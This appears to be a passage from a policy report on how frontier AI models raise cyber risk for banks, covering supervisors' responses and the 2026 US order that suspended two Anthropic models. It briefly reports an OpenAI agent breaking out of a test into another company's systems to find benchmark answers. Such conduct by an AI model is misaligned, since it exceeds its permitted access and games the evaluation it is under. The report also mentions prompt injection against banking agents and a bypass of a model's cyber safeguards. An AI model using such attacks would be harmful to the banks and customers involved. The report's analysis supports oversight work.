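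Other banks may refuse to lend because they are short of cash or can't tell whether the borrower's records are accurate. Adrian and colleagues want supervisors' exercises to include these effects, along with calls for margin, the collateral that traders post against possible losses. A firm that can't meet a margin call may have to sell assets quickly, which pushes down prices for everyone else. A central bank can stop this by lending if its own systems still work, so Adrian and colleagues want central banks to plan for emergency lending during a cyberattack.

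The last step is a loss of public confidence. Customers can usually wait a day for a payment if they trust that their balance is correct, so destroyed records are much more dangerous than delays. The UK Cabinet Office's *Malicious attack*, an entry in an older version of the government's risk register, describes a worst case in which an attack on a single infrastructure overwrites its data and disables it for at least a week, followed by a few weeks of partial service. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reports that in the 2026 register's worst case, restoring the systems could take years, and that doubts about balances could lead to widespread withdrawals.

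For this reason, Bailey stressed recovery as well as prevention. Hindustan Times' *G20 Warned Of Growing Threat to Financial Stability* quotes the letter on the need to restore systems and data from "bare metal", which means rebuilding them on empty machines. A bank that can do this from clean backups may be able to reopen with records that people trust.

The ESRB gives no probability for its scenario, and cheaper attacks don't by themselves make it likely. The scenario requires an attacker who wants the financial system to stop working. Most criminals don't want that, because they need payment systems to move what they steal.

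In the ESRB's mildest scenario, which follows more directly from cheap attacks, criminals rob smaller banks, other financial firms and crypto companies one at a time. Some crypto companies go bankrupt and one bank fails, but the wider system keeps running. Customers then move their deposits from small banks to large ones, and rating agencies downgrade the small banks, which raises their borrowing costs. The damage to small banks would be serious, but it would build over months or years, so supervisors would have time to respond.

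### The danger of patching too fast

A bank can also cause an outage while trying to prevent an attack. The ESRB fears that attackers could turn a released patch into an exploit faster than a bank can test and install the patch. The bank would then have to either leave a known flaw open or install a poorly tested fix.

The number of patches makes this worse. If 0.5% of urgent patches cause an outage, a bank that installs 20 a month can expect about one outage a year. At 100 a month, it can expect six. If it also cuts its testing and the failure rate doubles, it can expect 12.

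Banks that use the same software also tend to install the same patch at about the same time, so a faulty patch could take many of them down together. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, with no attacker involved. The ESRB cites estimates that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion.

Muncaster (2026), in *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*, reports that Bailey's letter also warned that faster patching could create new problems if firms' testing and recovery procedures don't adapt. Installing a patch on a few machines first, or at different banks on different days, would limit the damage from a faulty patch, but the machines or banks patched last would stay exposed for longer.

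How fast banks should install patches depends on how quickly attackers exploit new flaws. Martin reports that by the start of September, companies such as Microsoft were issuing visibly more patches, but nobody had yet seen widespread exploitation of the flaws they fixed. That is a reason to keep testing at least some patches before installing them, though attackers may only have been slow to start. Banks could reasonably rush patches for internet-facing systems and take longer over internal ones, especially if they can isolate the affected system in the meantime.

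Automated defence involves a similar trade-off. Adrian and colleagues want banks to detect and respond to attacks at machine speed, but the ESRB notes that an immediate automatic response can itself interrupt services. If a defensive system wrongly disconnects a payment server, customers can't pay, just as if an attacker had disconnected it.

### How long attackers might stay ahead

The ESRB makes the most definite forecast. It expects attackers to have a decisive advantage in the short to medium term, but thinks defenders will probably benefit more in the long run, as they did from earlier technologies. Aldasoro and colleagues report that Firefox's monthly security fixes rose sixfold after the Mythos announcement, and say it is unclear whether that pace will last or fall as the flaws run out. Adrian and colleagues expect a new balance at some point, but do not rule out that banks will need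 a fundamentally different approach to security.

The ESRB's optimism is plausible for software with a well-funded maker but less convincing for open-source projects, which already have a long backlog of unpatched flaws and keep adding more with new code.

The advantage could also last longer in some places than in others. Adrian and colleagues point out that banks in developing economies often depend on small vendors for custom software, which can take longer to patch. *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns* (Vasques, 2026) quotes a letter in which Bailey argued that uneven defences and recovery capacity could have consequences well beyond the country where an incident begins.

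### How much of the evidence comes from real attacks

Most of the evidence about frontier models comes from laboratory tests. The ESRB acknowledges that data on their real-world use are limited.

Adrian and colleagues use more data from actual intrusions. They cite CrowdStrike's findings that activity by attackers who use AI rose by 89% between 2024 and 2025, and that intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they entered to another. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and its figures don't show how much of the speed came from AI. The figures also predate Mythos Preview, so they don't reflect any effect of the newest models.

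Aldasoro and colleagues found that the US government's public database of software flaws gained about 10 critical flaws a day in 2022–25 and almost 20 a day between 1 April and 18 May 2026. The increase is consistent with the arrival of stronger AI models, but they warn that the count also grows with the software industry and the number of people looking for flaws. Because the database records reported flaws, the count may reflect the activity of defenders more than that of thieves.

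There is fairly good evidence for the early steps of the argument, that models can find and exploit flaws and that banks share software. The later steps, from simultaneous outages to a financial crisis, rest on reasoning and on accidents such as the CrowdStrike failure. They may still be right, and supervisors can't wait for a systemic attack to confirm that one is possible, but they should be open about how little they know about its probability.

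### What the documents ask of governments and laboratories

| Document | Preparing the financial system | Controlling or testing AI models |
|---|---|---|
| IMF note | Run exercises that combine outages with cash shortages; oversee shared suppliers | Coordinate safety testing internationally and make results easier to compare |
| BIS bulletin | Coordinate repairs; share information across borders | Get models to defenders before attackers; involve operators of key financial systems in testing before release |
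| ESRB report | Coordinate at EU level with AI companies, software makers and financial firms | Consider using the EU's AI Act |
| FSB chair's letter | Prepare for simultaneous disruption at several firms; strengthen recovery | Make safe release a priority worldwide |

The most specific request to the laboratories is for testing before release, so that operators of payment and settlement systems could run a new model on their own software and fix the flaws it finds before attackers get a similar model. Project Glasswing gave some companies this opportunity, but Anthropic chose which ones. Aldasoro and colleagues suggest only that authorities might encourage operators to take part. They do not say who would select the operators or how long a release should be delayed.

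A fixed testing period would probably help, since only a few operators run the main payment systems and the whole financial system depends on them. It would also give more people access to a dangerous model, and operators might have to let an AI company's systems process their private code. The benefit depends on how many serious flaws the operators can fix before the model is released.

The ESRB is more worried that European institutions won't get access at all. Most leading AI companies are American or Chinese, and European institutions had little access to Mythos Preview even before the US order in June. The ESRB fears that other governments could use access as leverage. It suggests that enforcing the AI Act, which applies to models on the EU market wherever their makers are based, might address some of its concerns. However, while the Act can keep unsafe models off the market, it doesn't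 give the EU power to make foreign companies offer their models to European banks.

Adrian and colleagues doubt that restricting access will be enough, because similar capabilities will spread. They also warn supervisors against relying on developers' own certifications or on benchmark scores. Mythos Preview scored 100% on one standard cyber test, so that test cannot measure stronger models.

Bailey placed more weight on how companies release their models. According to The Straits Times' *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability*, the letter says that many countries have no system for managing the deployment of advanced AI. But the FSB has no power over AI laboratories, and its recommendations do not bind its members, so Bailey could only ask governments to act.

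The G20's first response was weak. The US Treasury's *G20 Chair’s Statement* (2026), issued on 1 September, mentions AI's risks to finance and its use in cyber defence within a paragraph about growth. It contains no commitment on the release of models. *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) reports that in October the FSB finished its guidance on the responsible adoption of AI in the financial system, which is a different problem from deciding when a laboratory should release a model.

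### Weak passwords and old flaws

Some security specialists would rank the priorities differently, because they think most intruders don't need a new flaw. Intruders can steal a password or use an old flaw that a bank never patched. Adrian and colleagues note in a footnote that the vast majority of detected attacks involved no malware and that intruders moved through authorised routes. This only partly supports the specialists' view, since an attacker can break in through a software flaw and then use legitimate tools. But crypto thefts follow a similar pattern, with compromised keys, wallets and other infrastructure accounting for most of the money stolen in 2025.

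This view is probably right about the most common attacks. It is less persuasive about systemic risk, because a stolen password usually gives attackers access to only one bank, while a flaw in shared software can expose many. A password stolen from a major cloud provider would be an important exception.

AI also makes old weaknesses easier to exploit. It can write convincing messages that trick employees into giving up passwords, and it can search a bank's systems for known flaws that nobody has fixed. Better passwords, a second login check and prompt repair of known flaws would help against both kinds of attack. A bank with a long list of old flaws should usually start by fixing them, whether or not it can access the latest model.

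The two views have different implications for AI laboratories. Withholding a model that finds new flaws gives software makers time to repair them, but it does little to protect a bank whose employees reuse passwords, because criminals can already exploit that weakness with the models they have.

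## What financial supervisors asked of banks in 2026

Bank supervisors can press banks to repair old flaws and prepare to recover from an attack, though they can't stop criminals from using AI. Crisanto and colleagues list responses to Mythos Preview from financial authorities in 11 jurisdictions, mostly letters, statements and bulletins. Few of these responses created new duties, but they can still affect what banks must do, because banks already have a legal duty to manage operational risk and supervisors judge whether they have met it. An inspector who now believes that attackers can exploit a new flaw within hours may reject a patching schedule that was acceptable in 2025.

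### The UK joint statement

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, issued a joint statement with the Bank of England and the Treasury on 15 May 2026. They told firms that current frontier models can already achieve more than a skilled practitioner could, faster and at lower cost. This claim goes further than the results of the government's AI Security Institute, which had not shown that a model could break into a well-defended network.

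The authorities said first that boards and senior managers should understand the risk well enough to set a strategy and oversee the staff who manage it. Budgets should reflect the threat, especially where a firm still runs systems that vendors no longer support. AI can find flaws in these systems as easily as in new ones, but vendors no longer issue patches for them. Firms should also consider whether they have the right insurance.

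The authorities want firms to sort, assess and fix vulnerabilities more quickly, more often and in larger numbers, using automation where appropriate, and to control the operational risks of doing so. The statement gives no target time for repairs and no advice on whether to install a poorly tested patch or leave a flaw open, which is a hard decision for a bank's technology staff. The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, an industry body that the Bank of England co-chairs, was a little more specific in voluntary guidance it published in June. Crisanto and colleagues report that the group expects repair times to shrink from weeks to days, and sometimes to hours.

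Firms must also manage the risks from their suppliers. They should know which outside applications, code libraries and services connect to their networks, and be ready to deal with large numbers of flaws that others find in them. The authorities apply this to open-source software too. A bank can write a repair deadline into its contract with a cloud provider, but it has no contract with the volunteers who maintain a free encryption library. It can only install their fixes, help write them or stop using the software.

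The authorities named three protections that limit how much of a firm an attacker's model can reach: access controls, network security and data protection. They also asked firms to consider automated and AI-enabled defences that can respond about as fast as an AI-driven attack. In *United Kingdom* (2026), the law firm Baker McKenzie advises firms to write down why they did or didn't adopt such defences. If many firms follow this advice, firms will in practice have to justify not having a tool they were only asked to consider.

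On recovery, supervisors asked only that firms be able to respond to disruption and recover quickly, and that they consult a set of effective practices from October 2025. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story based on unnamed sources, reports that UK supervisors have since privately encouraged the largest banks to examine "bare metal" recovery, which Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey had stressed in the August letter to the G20. Bare metal recovery is expensive to set up and maintain, and the authorities did not plan to require it.

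According to a footnote, the May statement is not intended to introduce new expectations and only brings existing messages together. Baker McKenzie warns firms not to dismiss it for that reason, since supervisors will judge the same controls against a more dangerous threat. That seems right, but it leaves a bank unsure how strong its controls must be, and the bank may find out only when a supervisor criticises it.

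### What UK firms told the FCA

The FCA then asked firms how they were using, testing and preparing for the new models. It published the answers in September in *Frontier AI cyber resilience*, mainly so that small and medium-sized firms could learn from other firms.

Firms reported that they could now find flaws faster than they could deal with them. In some cases experts rejected a substantial proportion of the models' findings, but the genuine ones still put heavy pressure on the staff who write, test and install fixes. Open-source maintainers have the same problem. Banks have more money to hire people, but they also have to keep payments running during repairs.

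The models also changed which flaws firms thought they should fix first. A model can combine several minor flaws into a route to an important system, so a flaw with a low severity rating may matter more than a high-rated one that doesn't lead to such a system. Some firms now give more weight to which service an attack would interrupt. This is a practical argument against Anthropic's new disclosure deadlines, which rely on severity alone.

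The FCA also found that the benefit of a frontier model depended less on the choice of model than on the "harness", meaning the tools, controls and human checks around it. Without these, a model may produce a long list of technically possible findings that nobody can confirm or rank. TLT's *Frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026) notes that the Bank of England published an article on the same subject that day. If the firms are right about the harness, a small bank without access to the most restricted models is at less of a disadvantage than it might seem. However, the review summarises what firms told their regulator and gives no figures, so it can't show how large the backlog of repairs is or how much a better model would have helped.

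The FCA added questions for firms to consider, such as who is responsible for decisions about using these models, where repairs are likely to be delayed, and whether key suppliers are ready for more patches. It again said it was not introducing new rules. The law firm Linklaters thinks the review previews what supervisors are likely to ask.

### The European Central Bank's deadline

The European Central Bank (ECB) demanded a written action plan from each bank it supervises directly. Buch (2026), chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, made the demand in *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, a letter to the banks' chief executives dated 7 July. Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026) puts the number of banks at 110. Each plan was due by 31 October and had to set out concrete measures, the resources for them, the people responsible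 and the completion dates.

In the short term, Buch wanted banks to protect internet-facing systems first, speed up patching, improve monitoring and check that their suppliers could keep up. Longer-term measures included replacing outdated technology and dividing networks so that an intruder who gets in can't move freely. Buch also wanted banks to rehearse recovery from severe attacks, such as one that uses a zero-day to break into many systems at once.

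Buch also told banks to fix without delay the weaknesses found by earlier inspections and a 2024 cyber stress test. This may be the most useful part of the letter, because each bank already has a list of its own weaknesses and can't claim to be unsure what the supervisor wants.

The ECB gave banks some relief in return. It postponed its annual questionnaire on IT risk from September 2026 to February 2027 and offered to consider adjusting inspections case by case. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), a trade body, had asked for more. In *Frontier AI* (2026), a letter sent in May, AFME asked the ECB to cancel the questionnaire and to delay both inspections and tests in which specialists imitate real attackers. AFME argued that all three take up the time of the people who should be fixing flaws. That is a good reason to postpone a questionnaire, but a simulated attack can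 show a bank which flaws to fix first.

AFME also asked supervisors to tolerate more downtime so that banks could install patches. If supervisors punish every interruption, a bank has a reason to put off a patch that requires one, and the official documents mostly leave banks to resolve this conflict. Planned downtime at night is usually much less harmful than an attack during the day, though a bank could use the extra tolerance to excuse ordinary failures.

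Other central banks chose a softer approach. CNA's *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences* reports that Bailey called the ECB's warning sensible but said the Bank of England's approach was "not about issuing edicts". Michelle Bowman, the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued the same day for a lighter touch for lower-risk uses of AI. Euro-area banks had no access to Mythos at the time, so they had to plan for attacks by a kind of model they could not test on their own systems. The deadline also applied to some US groups. Pape notes in *ECB tells banks* that the ECB supervises the euro-area subsidiaries of JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley.

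The ECB's approach differs less from the others' than it might appear. Its letter relies on the EU's existing Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which sets rules for how financial firms manage technology risk. The Greek trade site InfoCom's *Η ΕΚΤ καλεί τις τράπεζες να ενισχύσουν την κυβερνοανθεκτικότητά τους* (2026) reported that the ECB planned no penalties for banks that failed to comply. But with written plans, supervisors can check whether banks do what they promised and compare one bank with another.

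By 9 November the ECB was assessing the plans, according to its *Written overview for the exchange of views of the Chair* (2026). The ECB intended to identify areas for improvement and share good practices with the industry.

Ten days later the ECB published the results of its annual review of banks. Europa Press' *El BCE alerta de que el golpe geopolítico tardará en aflorar* (2026) reports that 92% of them had deficiencies in cybersecurity, supplier management or IT controls. This shows that deficiencies were common, but not how serious they were at any particular bank. The results also came too soon after the deadline to show whether the plans were working.

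In the same review, the ECB halved the number of new corrective measures it imposed, and only 12% of them concerned operational risk. Bentzien (2026), in *EZB*, reports that operational and technology risks were still among the weakest-scoring categories. Earlier measures may already cover these weaknesses, but the combination of weak scores and few new measures still makes the ECB's follow-up on the action plans more important. For 2027 to 2029, it plans inspections of banks' cybersecurity and suppliers, simulated attacks under DORA and further analysis of AI-enabled threats.

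The ECB's incident data support the attention to suppliers. CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026) reports that about a fifth of cyber incidents at euro-area banks between the start of 2025 and September 2026 originated with outside providers. Malicious acts made up a relatively small share of major incidents, and most did little damage. The ECB still considered the threat serious enough to suggest telling bank customers to hold enough cash in case an attack affected their bank.

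Smaller euro-area banks, which national authorities supervise, did not receive Buch's letter. Those authorities are likely to make similar demands, according to Mondaq's *ECB Requires Significant Institutions To Address AI-enabled Cybersecurity Threats* (2026). Srinivasan (2026) reports in *European regulators call for stronger governance across financial sector* that by early August, European regulators had also urged insurers and investment firms to act.

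### How other supervisors responded

| Authority | Instrument in 2026 | Binding force | Public deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, FCA and UK Treasury | Joint statement, 15 May | No new expectations; existing rules apply | None |
| ECB | Letter to chief executives, 7 July | Banks must submit a plan; based on DORA | 31 October |
| Hong Kong Monetary Authority | Circular, June | Reminder to review existing defences | None reported |
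| Monetary Authority of Singapore | Taskforce with the banks' association | Cooperation and guidance | None reported |
| Japan's Financial Services Agency and central bank | Joint request for short-term measures | Formal request | None reported |
| Australia's prudential and securities regulators | Letters, 30 April and 8 May; checklist, August | Call to act under existing duties | None reported |
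| Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions | Two technology risk bulletins | Points for firms to consider | None reported |
| New York Department of Financial Services | Guidance for periods of heightened threat | Guidance | None reported |
| US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency | Framework for examiners, 4 November | No new requirements | None |

Crisanto and colleagues describe differences among these similar instruments. Hong Kong, for example, told banks to review their defences on the assumption that attacks will come at machine speed and scale, and is developing a new way to test how well banks respond and recover. Such a test could reveal more than a written plan, because a bank would have to show that it can restore its systems.

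Australia's prudential regulator paid more attention to who controls the models. In a speech on 24 June, it warned that a foreign government's decision about an AI company could interrupt critical work at an Australian bank. Twelve days earlier, a US order had cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models. The regulator also encouraged organisations with early access to frontier models to share what they learned.

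Japan and Singapore relied heavily on bringing banks and officials together. Japan's group also included technology firms, and its finance minister publicly called for faster patching. Canada focused on boards, asking that directors get timely information about how faster attacks could affect their bank's ability to prevent, detect and recover from them. New York's guidance covered reducing the number of systems exposed to attack, detecting threats and recovering from them.

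Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, changed its own working methods by creating a division to carry out "IT spotlight" inspections, which take far less time than a full review. These inspections help BaFin keep up with a threat that changes every few months, but they can miss problems that a longer inspection would find.

### Why supervisors sped up old rules

In a September paper, Crisanto and colleagues at the Financial Stability Institute found that authorities were reinforcing existing cyber rules and asking banks to carry them out faster, rather than writing separate rules for AI. The institute is the part of the Bank for International Settlements that supports financial supervisors.

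Good defences against cyberattacks are much the same whether the attacker is a person or an AI model. In both cases, banks need to know what systems they run, install patches, restrict access and keep clean backups. International standards already cover most of this. The Basel Committee, for instance, expects banks to identify their critical operations, map what these depend on and have a policy for managing patches.

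Rules tied to particular models would also quickly become outdated. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and released a successor about two months later, while a new banking regulation can take years. A general duty to manage cyber risk applies to each new model without an amendment, and supervisors can ask more of a large bank than of a small one.

Figures from the telecoms company Verizon, cited by Crisanto and colleagues, support the emphasis on patching. Attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 31% of breaches, compared with 13% for stolen or misused credentials. This was the first time that software flaws had ranked as the most common way in.

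The same figures also suggest the strongest objection to telling banks to repair flaws faster. Organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws that the US cyber agency had listed as critical in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The data cover many industries, and banks may do better. But if organisations are falling further behind under the existing rules, telling them to go faster won't help much unless they also get more staff, simpler systems or permission to interrupt services.

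A demand for faster patching is also hard to enforce without a deadline. A supervisor could require banks to fix internet-facing flaws within, say, three days of a patch's release, and then count the failures. The authorities have avoided this, probably because a fixed limit would push some banks to install untested patches. A target that requires banks to explain each exception in writing might work better than a rigid limit or no limit.

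AFME objects for a different reason, arguing that existing rules on reporting vulnerabilities were written for a less dangerous environment and that reports about unpatched flaws could help attackers. This argument is more persuasive for detailed technical reports than for a notice that an attack has happened. The reporting rules are a separate legal question, but the objection shows that keeping old rules isn't always the cautious choice.

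Old rules also fit poorly when banks use AI agents. Crisanto and colleagues recommend adding safeguards, including a list of the agents in use, records of what they do, limits on their access, human approval for high-impact actions and a reliable way to stop them. In July, an OpenAI agent broke out of a test and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while looking for benchmark answers.

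The paper is a good guide to what supervisors did, but it does not test whether banks became safer. The authorities it covers also commented on it before publication. Its finding that they were converging on a pragmatic response therefore describes their choices more than it gives independent evidence that they were right.

### The dispute over bank supervision in the United States

US supervisors focused more on how banks use AI. In October, Khaleej Times reported that the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, were questioning large, mid-size and smaller banks. They asked whether banks used Chinese-developed models and whether AI agents helped to identify and respond to attacks. They also asked what limits the agents had, whether the bank could trace their decisions, and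 how staff could shut them down. The agencies were still gathering information and had not told banks what to do.

On 4 November the OCC published a framework that shows examiners how to assess banks' use of AI. The framework calls AI "super intelligence", a term that PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026) traces to an executive order President Trump signed on 29 September. The term covers ordinary chatbots as well as the most advanced systems.

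The OCC's AI supervisory framework has 16 components under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. The OCC tells examiners to give more weight to what an AI system is allowed to do and how much harm a mistake would cause than to how advanced the technology is. As Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) explains, a simple agent that can start a payment may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The OCC sorts AI uses into four illustrative levels of risk.

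Under the framework, a human reviewer needs enough information, authority and practical ability to stop the system, and approval doesn't count for much if the reviewer only clicks a button. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that examiners may look at prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The attacker could then use an agent with access to payments to get into the bank.

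The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess themselves. It is a sensible guide to the risks of a bank's own AI, but it is less useful for deciding how quickly to patch systems against attacks that use someone else's AI.

By then critics had already questioned whether the agencies had enough people and power to supervise cyber risk. On 3 June Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that deregulation was leaving the financial system more exposed to AI-enabled attacks (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She cited a plan to cut the Federal Reserve's supervision staff by 30% and the loss of almost a third of the workforce at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which scans banks' internet-facing systems for flaws.

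Warren also criticized a rule that the OCC and the FDIC proposed in October 2025. It would narrow the meaning of an "unsafe or unsound" practice, the legal ground on which examiners can act against a bank. Examiners would have to show that material harm to the bank's finances was likely, not just possible. Under the proposal, poor cybersecurity could qualify as unsafe or unsound.

The word "likely" is a problem for cyber risk. A weakness with a 2% chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss has an expected loss of $200 million a year. That would justify expensive repairs, but few people would call the loss likely. A narrower rule might, though, stop examiners from spending time on minor paperwork faults. An exception for unlikely but very large losses would keep that benefit and answer much of Warren's objection.

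The criticism about staffing is harder to judge. Fewer examiners will probably mean fewer or shallower inspections, but the cuts alone don't show how many cyber specialists the agencies lost. The October questions are some evidence that supervision continued at banks of all sizes. But checking that a bank can shut down its agents is much harder than asking whether it can, and requires skilled staff.

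Most of the assurances regulators gave at a House hearing on 1 December concerned their own computers, according to FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*. Jonathan Gould, the head of the OCC, pointed to a new chief information security officer and to work on the agency's public-facing portals. Bowman said the Federal Reserve worked closely with the financial sector to understand how the sector used AI to find and patch flaws. Neither answer addresses Warren's point about the number of examiners or the legal standard they must meet.

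The regulators' own security matters because they hold sensitive information about every bank they supervise. A week earlier, the Treasury's financial crimes unit had taken some systems offline after an intruder gained access. Maxine Waters, the committee's senior Democrat, used the breach to question how seriously the administration took cyber threats, and promised a change of approach in January.

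### How far the rules reach into crypto

Crypto companies that hold customers' money can face much the same demands as banks. New York requires most companies that exchange or store cryptocurrencies for its residents to hold either a special licence, called a BitLicense, or a banking or trust charter. The state's cybersecurity regulation generally requires these companies, like the banks the state supervises, to test their defences, control access and plan for incidents.

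In the EU, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) requires crypto exchanges and custodians, which store crypto for customers, to obtain authorisation, and DORA then applies to them. They did not receive Buch's letter unless they were also among the ECB's banks, but they have similar duties to manage suppliers, test their systems and recover from attacks. The groups overlap, since about a third of the banks the ECB supervises directly have some crypto business.

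These rules address the largest known source of losses, since a supervisor can inspect how an exchange protects its keys and wallets. An exchange that operates and serves customers only outside New York and the EU is subject to neither set of rules.

Decentralised finance is much harder to supervise. MiCA's preamble excludes fully decentralised services that have no intermediary, but many projects are only partly decentralised. Hydration, for example, had people who could pause its network, and other projects have a company that runs the website or a small group that can change the code. A supervisor may be able to treat these people and companies as financial service providers, but it must first identify them and show that they have enough control.

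If a smart contract has no operator, there is nobody to carry out the demands in the UK statement. It has no board to learn about the risk and no technology team to install a patch, and often nobody can change the code. Restoring the program from a clean backup also doesn't bring back stolen money.

Supervisors can still act through the companies that deal with a smart contract. They can ask a licensed custodian to check the code before putting customers' money in it, and an exchange to watch for stolen funds. Some issuers of stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value, can freeze coins after a theft. But DORA's rules on suppliers depend largely on legal agreements that give the financial firm rights to information, inspection and exit. If a program has no owner, there is no one to sign such an agreement, so a cautious custodian may have to avoid it.

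People who use these programs directly, without an exchange or custodian, get none of this protection. Lawmakers could require developers to use an AI agent to scan new contracts before launch, but they could enforce this rule only against developers they can identify, and it would not cover contracts already running.

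## The June 2026 US order that cut off foreign users

Supervisors can tell banks to use AI to find and repair flaws, but they can't guarantee that the banks will have access to a good model. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, and foreign institutions that had just joined Project Glasswing lost a tool they had barely begun to test.

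### From release to recall

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on a Friday and took effect at once. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those who worked for the company. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

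On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. Crisanto and colleagues say there were 100 of them, including banks, government agencies and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 remained unavailable. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added a new safeguard, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

Foreign partners had to wait longer for Mythos 5. In Crisanto and colleagues' timeline, foreigners regained access to both models on 1 July, but Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still working with the government to widen access to Mythos 5. Quartz (2026) reported on 9 July that only a narrow set of American organisations had it. Foreign banks had therefore regained the version that blocks much security work, but not the one meant for defenders.

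### The legal basis and who was covered

Legally, the order required Anthropic to get a licence from the Commerce Department before giving foreigners access. Commerce imposed this requirement through an "is-informed" letter, which it uses to notify a single company privately that it now needs a licence. It can send such a letter without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires. Just Security notes that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to control exports of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the June order the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

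Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter cites two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, which does not obviously explain why the order also covered banks in Tokyo. The letter didn't specify which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

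The order, a control on exports, covered everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, as well as organisations not incorporated in the United States. American users also lost access, although the order did not cover them, and US organisations got Mythos 5 back only with the government's approval, presumably because many of them employ foreign nationals.

The legal basis for this is doubtful because users of Fable 5 never receive the model. They send questions over the internet and get answers, while the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, stay on a server. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But the Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service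 outside the rules.

Commerce could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on many of its answers. Harvard Law Review argues that this probably wouldn't be enough, because the rules don't treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an expert could, with much work, reconstruct the source code from it.

Lawfare is less critical of the government and calls the legal framework at least "facially plausible". The two views are compatible. Commerce clearly has the power to send such letters, but it is harder to show that answering a question is an export. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls.

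### The dispute over the evidence

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards against cyber misuse. The same day, Anthropic objected that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It had seen a report that it believed was behind the order, and said the software flaws described there were minor, already known and could be found by other public models. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law. It argued that if every narrow bypass justified a recall, companies would essentially have to stop releasing new frontier models.

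Anthropic's first statement did not mention the most serious result in the Amazon report, a demonstration of how to exploit one flaw. Anthropic later published test results showing that all eight other models it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If the tests are right, this result gave attackers nothing new. But the tests don't show how much further a determined attacker could have gone with the same method, which would worry a cautious official.

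The government gave its account mainly in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, appeared before a House committee. S&P Global (2026) reports that a member asked about a newspaper story that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the order. Kessler would not confirm or deny it, but said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". For the analysis itself, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of Commerce. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licences, did not have to approve the letter.

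The public learned very little from this about what CAISI had found. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that had prompted the order. Most of what outsiders know about the evidence also comes from Anthropic.

Relations between the US government and Anthropic were already bad. The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic's Fable 5. Here's why* reports that the government had put Anthropic on a supply-chain blacklist after the company reportedly refused to let it use the models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. This history makes the lack of published evidence more damaging, because outsiders can't easily rule out a political motive. However, the government also restrained OpenAI two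 weeks later, which suggests it was not just punishing Anthropic.

Officials had a good reason to keep the method secret until Anthropic had blocked it. They could still have said how serious they thought it was. Anthropic is now drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, which would score a bypass on four things:

- how far it takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it makes possible
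- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack
- how easily someone could find or obtain it

A government could publish scores like these without describing the method, much as Anthropic's public list gives the severity of a software flaw but not the project's name. The companies drafting the scale also make or sell the models, so an independent body would have to do the scoring.

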